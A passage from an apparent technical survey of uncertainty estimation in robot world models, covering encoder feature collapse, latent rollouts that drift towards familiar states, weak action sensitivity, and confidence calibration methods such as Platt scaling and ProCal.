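For a network trained on CIFAR-10, DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.977 for an ensemble of five and 0.944 for the entropy of a single network. On ImageNet-O, a harder set of images that classifiers tend to mistake for ImageNet classes, DDU with a residual network scored 0.594, which was better than an ensemble of three at 0.555 but not far above chance. With VGG-16, which had neither residual connections nor spectral normalization, feature density scored 0.517.

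The gap between the two tests supports Yang and colleagues' criticism of common benchmarks. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in so many ways that a detector can succeed without the detail that matters. Yang and colleagues propose holding out some classes of a single dataset, so that familiar and unfamiliar images share a general appearance. For a robot, a steel block on the usual table resembles this harder test.

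### Training an encoder to keep more information

Another group of methods penalizes lost information instead of controlling distances. MIR, one of the methods that Postels and colleagues compare, adds a decoder that has to reconstruct the image from a hidden layer:

loss = task loss + λ · ‖x − dec(h(x))‖².

Contrastive training has the same aim and teaches the network to distinguish individual images. Invertible networks go further because they cannot lose any information before their final stage, but they must keep as many dimensions as the input, and their training is often unstable.

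These methods don't require a fixed distance between images, but a reconstruction loss still measures pixel distance. In the example above, reconstructing the steel block as wood adds 25 to the squared error, while a slight error in the room's brightness adds 100. The loss also applies only to training images, so it does not prevent errors on unfamiliar ones, such as when Hansen and Wang's tokenizer reconstructed an unfamiliar maze with familiar walls.

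### Do the scores identify wrong predictions?

An encoder that avoids collapse makes it possible to detect unfamiliar inputs with a score, but a robot needs to identify wrong predictions. Postels and colleagues tested whether such scores can do this on images that shifted gradually away from the training data. Most of the methods they tested don't output probabilities, so they could not use ECE and instead measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect predictions. They call this calibration, but it tests only how the score ranks predictions.

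Two of the datasets contain CIFAR photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The other two contain street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. Cityscapes-C applies artificial corruptions to real photographs, while CARLA-C uses a driving simulator to lower the sun and increase the rain. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
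|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

DDU did worse than the entropy of an ordinary network on all four datasets, and worse than chance on CARLA-C, the driving-simulator dataset. Its density responds to every change in the features, even those that don't affect the answer. At dusk, for example, the whole street may look unfamiliar while the network still labels the road correctly. SNGP did better, probably because its uncertainty comes from the prediction itself. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat the ordinary network, but it was marginally behind on CARLA-C.

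In a test on rotated digits with varying regularization strength, stronger regularization was clearly associated with a better ranking of errors only for MIR (Spearman correlation 0.96). This favours keeping information over preserving distances, but the test used a small network on simple images.

No direct rebuttal seems to exist, but later methods address parts of the criticism. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, drop the Lipschitz constraint. Their network compares each embedding with a set of learned reference vectors, and extra loss terms keep those vectors apart. They report better detection than other single-pass methods on image and text benchmarks, but this does not by itself answer the objection about wrong predictions.

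In *Density-Softmax*, Bui and Liu (2024) address that objection more directly by scaling the density to between 0 and 1 and multiplying the classifier's raw class scores by it. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, a density of 1 gives a confidence of 0.98, while a density of 0.1 gives 0.60. They report results competitive with ensembles on shifted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet. However, their regularizer controls only how much the encoder can stretch a change in the image. The encoder can still shrink a change to zero, so a steel block could still get the same density as a wooden one.

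### Large frozen encoders

All of these methods were designed for classifiers that learn their own features. DINO-WM instead uses a DINOv2 encoder that was trained on a large and varied collection of images and then frozen, so training on robot recordings cannot make it discard the difference between steel and wood.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) shows what such an encoder can and cannot detect. Each dataset covered one narrow domain, such as satellite images, tissue slides or playing cards. Some unfamiliar images came from other domains, and others from classes held out of the same dataset. The table shows the average AUROC over ten datasets, using nearest-neighbour distance as the score.

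| Encoder | Held-out classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| Frozen check, then fine-tuned check | 0.739 | 0.990 |

Fine-tuning made the encoder better at detecting new classes but worse at detecting other domains. The paper's explanation is that training removes features shared by every training image because they do not help distinguish the classes. Using the frozen and fine-tuned encoders in sequence recovers most of each one's strength. However, the frozen encoder's check can fail if the training set contains outliers. A dataset of rocks that included a marble countertop had such a wide range of distances that the threshold accepted many unrelated images.

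These results suggest that a robot using distances in frozen DINOv2 features would detect an unfamiliar kitchen far more reliably than an unfamiliar block on the usual table. The experiments involved neither robots nor dynamics, so the size of the difference may not be the same for a robot.

Even a frozen encoder can map a changed input to a familiar embedding, so that a detector using the embedding misses the change. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses embeddings from the robot policy's own encoder. A small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data, and a large copying error marks a new observation as unfamiliar. The paper argues that anomalies in this embedding space indicate failures better than anomalies in the raw images, which supports discarding some details, such as the pattern of a tablecloth.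 But if the encoder gives steel and wooden objects the same embedding, the networks receive the same input for both, and the error does not change.

### JEPA encoders with a Gaussian target

LeWorldModel's encoder has no such outside knowledge. Its regularizer, SIGReg, comes from *LeJEPA* (2025). SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and penalizes projections that do not look like draws from a standard Gaussian.

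SIGReg prevents total collapse. When Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) removed it from LeWorldModel in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, planning success fell from 49 to 2 percent on PushT and from 82 to 11 percent on a reaching task. Without SIGReg, the planner assigned nearly the same cost to every plan.

But a Gaussian distribution over the training set does not imply the two-sided Lipschitz condition, as Wang and colleagues point out. An encoder can spread block positions into a perfect Gaussian and ignore the material altogether. They state the condition in terms of the simulator's physical state s instead of pixels:

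μ · ‖s − s′‖ ≤ ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

This is a better standard for a robot because a longer slide now counts as a larger change, and dimmer light doesn't count as a change. However, it covers only the quantities in s, which usually don't include material.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives conditions under which the embedding recovers the variables that generate the images, up to a linear map. If that map is invertible, it satisfies both bounds. The guarantee depends on those variables having a Gaussian distribution. It also covers only variables that vary in the training data, so it does not cover material if every training block is wooden.

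SIGReg can also miss a partial collapse of the training embeddings. If they occupy only r of d dimensions, their variance differs from one random direction to another, and the size of this variation is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)).

Sampling noise in a batch of n embeddings adds about 2/n. With 48 of 64 dimensions in use and a batch of 256, the collapse adds 0.010 and the noise adds 0.008, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from noise. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* confirmed this with batches optimized to fool SIGReg's test, which accepted all the batches that used 48 dimensions and 90 percent of those that used 32. Larger batches made the test stricter, but more random directions did not. PolarReg, the paper's replacement for SIGReg, controls the lengths and directions of embeddings separately. The paper reports that the length then works as a confidence score and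 reliably detects images from other domains.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 directly test robot encoders for feature collapse. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests driving policies that use frozen DINO features under shifted conditions, but it measures completed routes and infractions, not uncertainty. For LeWorldModel, the closest evidence is that Fang and colleagues' detection results are worse with the planning embedding than with patch features. This is consistent with the encoder losing information, but the information could also survive in a form that embedding distances do not reflect. A direct test would change one property of a familiar object, such as its material, and measure how far the embedding moves and how much the prediction error grows.

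## Dynamics models that become confident while their predictions go wrong

Even when an encoder gives steel and wooden blocks clearly different embeddings, the dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state, can lose the evidence that one of them is unfamiliar. During a rollout, it can move an unfamiliar state towards familiar ones, where uncertainty is low. It can also respond so weakly to the action that an untried push produces nearly the same predicted state as a familiar push.

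### Rollouts that drift towards familiar states

Suppose a block's position is a single number, and the training data cover only positions near 0. The block rests at 3 and nothing touches it, so it stays there, but the dynamics model predicts that each position will be 0.7 times the previous one. An ensemble's disagreement is 0.1 times the distance from 0, so it correctly measures how unfamiliar each predicted position is.

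| Step | Real position | Imagined position | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.03 | 1.97 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.08 | 2.92 | 0.01 |

By step 10, the imagined block is in familiar territory and the disagreement is almost zero, but the real block has not moved.

Berger and colleagues looked for this pattern in recurrent state-space models. They trained one version with Gaussian latent variables and one with categorical ones on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds, for a million environment steps per run. The uncertainty score was the disagreement among the five extra predictors.

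To measure physical error, they trained a decoder to recover body positions from the latent state. They then executed each imagined action sequence in the simulator and compared the decoded positions with the simulated ones. For each run, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and generated ten 50-step rollouts from each.

When the model received a new image at every step, its error stayed low from familiar starts and fell from unfamiliar ones, because the images corrected the latent state. Without new images, as in Dreamer's policy training, the error grew from both kinds of start, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and soon fell to the same level.

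In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run, the model also consistently overestimated the reward when it had no new images, but predicted it accurately when it did. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions coincide with successful behaviour, which is plausible because a trained policy spends much of its time doing the task well. A planner that subtracts a penalty for disagreement would not correct the error, because disagreement is low in those regions.

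An ensemble that works directly on physical states, such as joint angles and velocities, also made wrong predictions from an unfamiliar start on a similar cheetah task. Its predictions became unstable, but its uncertainty remained high, and a planner could have used that uncertainty to detect that the predictions were unreliable.

The evidence that disagreement does not track physical error is stronger than the evidence for the drift that may explain it. To show the drift, Berger and colleagues reduced the latent states to two dimensions and drew arrows for the average movement at each point. They overlaid individual rollouts, which merged into the main flows. They describe this analysis as qualitative and not definitive. It uses only the best training run for each task. Also, latent states that look close in two dimensions may be far apart in the full latent space.

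Another weakness is that the "unfamiliar" starting states were chosen for their high disagreement. Some of the highest scores will be high partly by chance, so later scores would tend to fall even if the rollouts did not drift. Choosing states by an independent measure, such as distance to the training states, would avoid this problem. The result from familiar starts is more robust. Selecting those states favoured unusually low scores, so later scores would tend to rise by chance, but they stayed low while the physical error grew.

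### Evidence from other world models

Later studies of models with frozen image encoders reproduce only part of this pattern. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five versions of PreJEPA, a predictor that uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, on the cheetah task. The futures predicted under different actions lay closer together than the real ones, and they moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories. All five versions did this, both with actions like those of a trained policy and with random actions. But the results did not meet the combined criterion for an attractor Vakalis had set in advance.

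Disagreement between the five versions was useful only near the training data. Its rank correlation with the error in the predicted features was 0.68 for policy-like actions and 0.03 for random ones.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, did not find the fall in disagreement in DINO-WM. They trained three predictors on Push-T and used a decoder to measure how far the imagined block was from the real one. Over 50-step rollouts, disagreement rose roughly linearly but ranked physical errors less well, with the correlation falling from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by step 15. When they pooled all steps, the step number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

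Results for unfamiliar action sequences were closer to those for recurrent models. By step 10, these sequences had raised the physical error from 38 to 99 pixels, a factor of 2.6, but raised disagreement among the three predictors by a factor of only 1.2. By step 50, disagreement was lower than for ordinary actions. The predictors had received only about 5 percent of the training steps of the released DINO-WM model, so a fully trained ensemble might disagree by a different amount.

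Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared recurrent and transformer models in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*. In one test, they trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room and checked whether uncertainty was higher inside it. In another, they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and divided the resulting uncertainty by its value under the original actions. The table shows the results when uncertainty is measured as disagreement among five networks. The ratios from the second test cover three movement tasks and Crafter, a survival game.

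| World model | Type | New room, AUROC | Random actions, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent | 0.33 | 0.91 to 1.04 |
| R2-Dreamer | Recurrent | 0.33 | 0.96 to 1.33 |
| EMERALD | Transformer | 0.83 | 1.01 to 1.72 |
| OC-STORM | Transformer | 0.59 | 0.86 to 4.18 |

In the recurrent models, disagreement was usually lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze, and random actions barely changed it in most tasks. The transformers did better, though not on every task. These tests measure whether disagreement responds to something new, not whether it tracks the error over a rollout, so they suggest that the problem is worse in recurrent models but do not show that transformers are free of the drift.

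### Models that barely respond to actions

People who record robot data usually avoid accidents, so they push a block gently when it is near the edge of a table. The training set contains many images of a block near the edge but no hard pushes there. A model can fit these data by learning that a block near the edge moves only a little, whatever the action. For a hard push, it will predict that the block stays safely on the table. This predicted state is close to many training states, so a score based on distance to the training data does not flag it.

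Hansen and Wang call this failure action-marginalized hallucination. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, studied how it affects the detection of unfamiliar actions. They trained DreamerV3 on overhead images of a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed past a round obstacle. The training set contained no collisions. It had many images from near the obstacle, but little variety in steering there, because only some steering commands were safe.

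Everywhere in the simulator, including near the obstacle, full left and full right steering produce headings about 7 degrees apart after one step. The learned model predicted a much weaker response near the obstacle, and the gap between the real and predicted responses widened as the steering moved further from the recorded command.

The uncertainty scores were too low. The average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the alarm threshold for every change in steering that Yu and colleagues tried. Ensemble disagreement sometimes fell as the change grew. A flow-based score responded best but still let some dangerous commands through.

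### When a wrong prediction must pass

Yu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a detector must accept a bad prediction. Fix the current image, and let u* be a recorded action and u another action at distance d from it. H(u) is the embedding of the real next image, and F(u) is the model's prediction. For all actions within a radius r of u*, suppose that

‖H(u) − H(u*)‖ ≥ m·d and ‖F(u) − F(u*)‖ ≤ L·d, with m > L.

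The real outcome thus changes by at least m per unit of action, and the prediction by at most L. The result also depends on four other quantities:

- ε₀ is the prediction error for the recorded action.
- γ is the amount by which the score for the recorded action lies below the alarm threshold.
- K is the largest change in the score per unit of change in the prediction.
- E is the error that the detector ought to catch.

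Proposition 1 states that the detector accepts every available action with

(E + ε₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ min(r, γ/(K·L)),

even though its prediction error is greater than E.

The proof compares how far the score and the real outcome can move. The score rises by at most K·L·d, so it stays at or below the threshold if K·L·d ≤ γ. The real outcome moves by at least m·d and the prediction by at most L·d. Since the outcome and prediction start ε₀ apart, the error is at least (m − L)·d − ε₀.

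With m = 1, L = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.05, E = 0.35, K = 1, γ = 0.2 and r = 1, the lower limit is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5 and the upper limit is min(1, 0.2/0.2) = 1. The detector therefore accepts every action that deviates by more than 0.5 and up to 1, although each has an error above 0.35. At a deviation of 0.8, for example, the score rises by at most 0.16, while the error is at least 0.59.

The next table changes one quantity at a time.

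| Change | Lower limit | Upper limit | Guaranteed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | Between 0.50 and 1.00 |
| No error for the recorded action (ε₀ = 0) | 0.44 | 1.00 | Between 0.44 and 1.00 |
| Stricter threshold (γ = 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.25 | None |
| More responsive model (L = 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.33 | None |

Removing the error for the recorded action widens the range of guaranteed failures, so good accuracy on recorded actions does not prevent them. A stricter threshold removes these failures but also rejects more familiar actions. A more responsive model removes them at the same threshold.

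The proposition gives conditions under which the detector is certain to fail, but it does not cover every failure, so "None" does not mean that the detector works. The proposition also concerns only a single prediction step, and an accepted error is not always dangerous.

The basic version assumes the score depends on the action only through the predicted next state. If the score can also change directly with the action, by up to K_u per unit, the upper limit becomes min(r, γ/(K_u + K·L)). With K_u = 0.5 in the original example, the limit falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the guaranteed failures disappear. This supports scoring the state and action together, as Seo and colleagues do.

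### A penalty for weak responses

To make the model more responsive, Yu and colleagues add a term to its training loss. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the predicted next state with respect to the action, and let ‖J‖² be the sum of its squared entries. The penalty is

max(0, g − ‖J‖²),

where g is a target. With a target of 8, a model with ‖J‖² = 3 incurs a penalty of 5, and a model at or above 8 incurs none. The program estimates ‖J‖² from five random directions, so it never has to compute the full matrix.

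The penalty applies only to transitions in well-covered regions, because a strong response in sparse regions could amplify errors there. The program identifies well-covered regions by nearest-neighbour distance. In the vehicle experiment, it selects the 30 percent of training transitions closest to others and updates the selection every 10,000 steps. Training time rose from 23.1 to 27.6 hours.

The method doesn't need examples of what other actions would have done, but without them it can't teach the model the correct response, even though it can make the response larger.

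Yu and colleagues tested the scores as safety filters for a controller that steers at random. They set each score's threshold to accept about 90 percent of familiar transitions. When a command's score exceeded the threshold, the filter replaced the command with the sampled alternative that had the lowest score. The table gives the share of 200 trials without a collision. "Action recovery" is an alternative training method in which an extra network has to infer the action from two consecutive latent states.

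| Training | Nearest neighbour | Flow | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Action recovery | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Penalty on all transitions | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Penalty on well-covered transitions | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The selective penalty gave the best result for every score. With 200 trials per figure, the gain is clear for the nearest-neighbour score and borderline for the flow, but for the ensemble it could easily be due to chance. The choice of score mattered more than the penalty, since the flow did better with ordinary training than either of the other scores with the penalty.

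The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because its members learned to imitate the finished dynamics model rather than the real transitions, so they could agree on that model's mistakes. The ensemble members in Berger and colleagues' experiments learned from encoded real observations, so the two sets of ensemble results are not directly comparable.

The second experiment used a simulated Franka arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The ensemble score was used in a reachability filter, which also rejects actions that lead towards states with no acceptable action left. Without a filter, a fixed, imperfect policy failed in 24.3 percent of 1,000 trials. The filter reduced this to 19.6 percent with the ordinary model and 15.0 percent with the penalized one.

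In another comparison, each policy was trained inside the corresponding world model. The penalty reduced failures from 11.8 to 4.7 percent but raised the share of unfinished trials from 1.3 to 5.3 percent. Accepting 95 percent of familiar transitions instead of 90 gave 8.5 percent failures and 0.7 percent unfinished trials, both lower than with the ordinary model. The target g also needs tuning, because raising it from 8 to 12 increased failures to 12.8 percent, slightly more than with no penalty.

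Yu and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot that walked at a fixed speed and could turn left, turn right or go straight. The training data was one hour of collision-free driving. In 50 trials with random commands, the penalty raised the success rate from 0.24 to 0.38 for the nearest-neighbour score and from 0.90 to 1.00 for the flow. These are gains of seven and five successful trials, so both are uncertain.

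For the ensemble, which again used a reachability filter, success rose from 0.15 to 0.75. This is by far the largest gain, but neither figure is a whole number of successes out of 50 trials, so the number of trials behind them is unclear.

### Action effects in JEPA models

Models that predict embeddings without reconstructing images can also ignore actions. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) reports an extreme case in a task that requires inferring the direction of a hidden motion from the final predicted state. Its recurrent JEPA baseline scored 0.530 whether it received correct, shuffled, wrong or no actions, because it gave the same answer for all 500 test examples and that answer was right for 265 of them. The paper's proposed model scored 0.770 with the correct actions and 13 points less with the wrong ones.

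A model can also respond strongly to actions and still predict the wrong effect. Vakalis tested this by changing the motor commands of the simulated cheetah and measuring the effect on its speed after five steps. A decoder estimated the effect once from the real later images and once from the model's imagined state. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means one no better than predicting no effect.

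| Model | R² from real images | R² from imagined states |
|---|---|---|
| PreJEPA, five versions | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| LeWorldModel, three versions | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |

PreJEPA shrinks the effects of actions almost to zero, the weakness Yu and colleagues describe. LeWorldModel's latent state, by contrast, changes in roughly the right direction overall, but the part of the change related to speed points in the wrong direction and is 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A penalty for weak responses would probably not help, because the response is already strong. The severity varies, and on a second task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, only one of three LeWorldModel versions did worse than predicting no effect.

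Recent methods train JEPA models to preserve information about the action. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) trains the model to recover the action from the difference between two latent states. *AD-WM* (2026) applies a similar requirement to the predicted transition, so the action must be recoverable from the prediction itself. This should prevent different actions from leading to identical predictions, but it does not ensure that the predictions are correct. A model can consistently swap the effects of a hard push and a gentle one, and another network could still recover the action from its predictions.

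### Changes in the physics

Dynamics models can also miss a change in how objects move. Khan and Šiljak tested this in DINO-WM by changing the simulator partway through 200 rollouts. Here the model received real images and predicted only one step ahead, so its inputs could contain evidence of the change. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplied the physical error and the disagreement.

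| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting | No real change | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal rollouts went off in only 2 percent of the slippery-floor rollouts. The lighting change raised disagreement the most, although it had no effect on the block.

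A small classifier could distinguish the slippery floor from the normal one using the frozen encoder's embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder was not the main cause. Khan and Šiljak tested whether the predictor used this information by replacing the two earlier frames in its input with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, the latent error of the released DINO-WM model fell by 2.5 percent. Using earlier frames from a different scene increased the error by 6 to 65 percent across the models and floors tested. The predictor therefore used the content of the earlier frames but almost none of the motion between them.

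This happened because the friction never varied in the training data, and on the normal floor the block moved only while the pusher touched it. The current image and the action were almost enough to predict the next state, so learning from the block's motion would have improved the model's predictions during training only slightly.

### What a better score could repair

Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from how recurrent state-space models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot remove it. They suggest changing the latent space or the training method, but they have not tested either change.

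A better score could sum the disagreement over the rollout, so that high disagreement at earlier steps still counts. In the example of the block at position 3, the disagreement falls to 0.01 by step 10, but the sum over the first ten predictions is 0.97. A planner could use this sum to detect that the rollout had passed through unfamiliar states.

Wen and colleagues developed a method along these lines for models with categorical latent states. It treats the outputs of the transition network as amounts of evidence for each possible outcome. If the total evidence is S, the doubt is

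u = W/(W + S),

where W is a constant, usually 2. Eight units of evidence give a doubt of 0.2, and no evidence gives a doubt of 1. An extra training term pushes the evidence towards zero wherever recorded transitions do not support it. The method then converts each step's doubt into a trust value and multiplies these values along the rollout. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 reduce the trust to about 0.37, and it stays there even if every later state looks familiar.

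The single-step doubt reacted to the new room and to random actions in all four world models. To test the accumulated trust, Wen and colleagues discarded the least trusted fifth of the imagined steps on the cheetah task. This removed 32 percent of the prediction error, while discarding the fifth with the highest single-step doubt removed 19 percent. Much of the benefit comes from discarding late steps, which tend to have larger errors. When they compared only steps at the same depth, the gain averaged 11 percent over ten runs.

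Adding up disagreement across steps can fail to track error. When Berger and colleagues started from familiar states, disagreement was low at every step while the physical error grew. In that case, a running total of disagreement would mostly reflect the number of steps.

Yu and colleagues argue that changing the score after training does not fully solve the problem for models that respond weakly to actions. In their results, though, switching the score from nearest-neighbour distance to the flow raised success from 0.60 to 0.91 with the same dynamics model, and the penalty then added another five points.

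Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem on the slippery floor, because members that all ignore the block's motion have no basis for disagreement. They propose predictors that infer properties such as friction from recent movement. Surprise doubled on the slippery floor, but only after the robot had acted.

Combining scores does not reliably help either. Vakalis added a measure of distance from the training data to ensemble disagreement, which slightly improved the ranking of errors for PreJEPA. The same formula worsened the ranking for two other models, lowering the correlation with error from 0.776 to 0.756 for TD-MPC2, a world model that also learns from rewards, and from 0.417 to 0.388 for LeWorldModel. A correction that works for one world model therefore needs retesting before a robot relies on it in another.

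## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities and thresholds

To estimate how likely a robot's next push is to fail, developers must convert a raw score, such as an ensemble disagreement of 0.3, into a probability. Alternatively, they can choose a score threshold above which the robot stops. Both methods use held-out examples, which have known outcomes and were not used to train the model. How well either method works depends on how closely these examples match the conditions the robot meets later.

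### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of a classifier. The network computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The method divides all the logits by the same number T before converting them to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split, and a T below 1 moves them apart. With two classes whose logits differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out examples.

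Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, turns any single score s into a probability of success:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).

The constants a and b are also fit by minimizing the negative log-likelihood. Because s can be a distance or an ensemble disagreement, the method suits latent-space predictors that have no class probabilities. Zollo and Zemel fit a separate map of this kind to each dimension of a robot's command. A Platt map preserves the order of the cases, so it can correct the predicted probabilities but can't improve the AUROC.

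Both methods assume that a given score corresponds to the same chance of error in use as on the held-out examples. For example, a Platt map with a = −4 and b = 3 assigns a confidence of 0.73 to a push with a disagreement of 0.5. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test, disagreement fell by 23 percent although the error grew, so this map would raise the confidence to 0.81.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They found that corrections fitted after training, such as temperature scaling, became less effective as the shift grew, while ensembles stayed better calibrated.

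### Preventing overconfidence during training

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent overconfidence instead of correcting it afterwards. They found that several image and language models were best calibrated early in training. Further training improved accuracy only slightly but made the models much too confident.

Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model from this early stage and adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

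L = L_class + α · KL(p_early ‖ p) + β · KL(q_early ‖ p).

Here p is the current prediction for an example and p_early is the prediction from the saved early copy of the model. The other target, q_early, depends on how close the example's early features are to the average features of each class. If the early copy gave no class a high probability, the penalties discourage the model from later giving one class a probability near 1.

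One test used the language model Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The table gives its ECE on familiar questions and on three other question sets.

| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.254 | 0.125 |

EUA-Cal cut the error by about half or more on every set, but its error on CommonsenseQA was still more than seven times its error on familiar questions. The main comparisons leave out temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the gain a single well-chosen temperature would have brought. EUA-Cal also needs class probabilities, so it cannot be applied to DINO-WM and LeWorldModel in their usual form.

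### Errors that averages hide

ECE can be low even when the calibration error is large in a sparse region, such as the area around the gripper in a predicted video. As another example, a system might assign a confidence of 0.90 to every push. Slow pushes make up 95 percent of the cases, and 90 percent of them succeed. Fast pushes make up the other 5 percent, and only half succeed. The overall success rate is 0.88, so the ECE is 0.02, but the gap between confidence and success rate for fast pushes is 0.40.

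Recalibration barely helps here. A Platt map fitted to this mixture would lower every confidence to 0.88 and bring the ECE to zero. But the gap between confidence and accuracy for fast pushes would still be 0.38, and the predictor would become slightly underconfident on slow pushes.

In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in 504 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They computed each image's proximity D from its average distance, in the classifier's feature space, to its 10 nearest neighbours in a held-out set. A low D means the image lies in a sparse region. They then compared images of similar confidence from sparse and dense regions.

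In over 80 percent of the models, accuracy differed significantly between images from sparse regions and images from dense regions, and most models were less accurate on the sparse-region images. Xiong and colleagues call this proximity bias. It tended to be larger in transformers than in convolutional networks, and temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce it. Overfitting may be part of the cause, since accuracy in sparse regions was about 32 percentage points lower on validation images than on training images, compared with 0.6 points in dense regions.

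To measure the bias, they extend the ECE so that it compares cases with the same confidence and the same proximity:

PIECE = E |P(correct | p̂, D) − p̂|,

where p̂ is the stated confidence. PIECE is never smaller than the ECE, because errors in opposite directions can no longer cancel between regions. If proximity separates the slow pushes from the fast ones, the PIECE in the example is 0.02 before recalibration and 0.038 after it. The ECE falls to zero while the PIECE nearly doubles.

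Their correction, ProCal, has two versions. One sorts held-out examples into bins by both confidence and proximity, then shifts the confidence in each bin towards its accuracy:

p̂_new = p̂ + λ · (accuracy of the bin − mean confidence of the bin).

With the default λ of 0.5, the confidence for fast pushes drops from 0.90 to 0.70. A λ of 1 would give the correct 0.50, but it would also keep all the sampling noise of a small bin. If 1,000 held-out pushes include 50 fast ones, the success rate measured for the fast ones has a standard error of 0.07. The other version estimates the density of correct and incorrect cases at each combination of confidence and proximity, then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an answer is correct.

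On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plant and animal photographs with many rare species, temperature scaling alone gave an ECE of 0.020 and a PIECE of 0.023. Adding ProCal reduced them to 0.007 and 0.014. The gains were smaller when Xiong and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of text sources and tested it on others. There, adding ProCal to temperature scaling reduced PIECE only from 0.030 to 0.028. Adding it to isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the confidences, made both measures slightly worse.

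ProCal does not help against feature collapse. If a steel block has the same embedding as a wooden one, its proximity is high, so the prediction keeps its high confidence.

Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, set a stricter standard. For every input i, the predicted class probabilities must match the class frequencies among its neighbours:

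‖p̂ᵢ − Σⱼ Wⱼ yⱼ‖₁ ≤ ε.

The vector yⱼ marks the true class of neighbour j. The weights Wⱼ sum to 1 and are larger for closer neighbours. Given enough data, a model that meets this standard everywhere is also well calibrated overall, but the pushes show that a model can be well calibrated overall without meeting the standard everywhere.

The LoCal Nets method trains a small network on top of a classifier. The network learns new features and logits together, using a loss that measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between predicted and local frequencies. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average local error by 36 percent and the largest local error by 64 percent.

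Local frequencies are hard to estimate where there are few neighbours. If the recorded pushes closest to a fast push are all slow, with a success rate of 0.90, a model that predicts 0.90 for the fast push meets the definition. Barbera and colleagues acknowledge that the definition requires agreement with the local estimate, which may differ from the true probability.

### Scaling the two kinds of uncertainty separately

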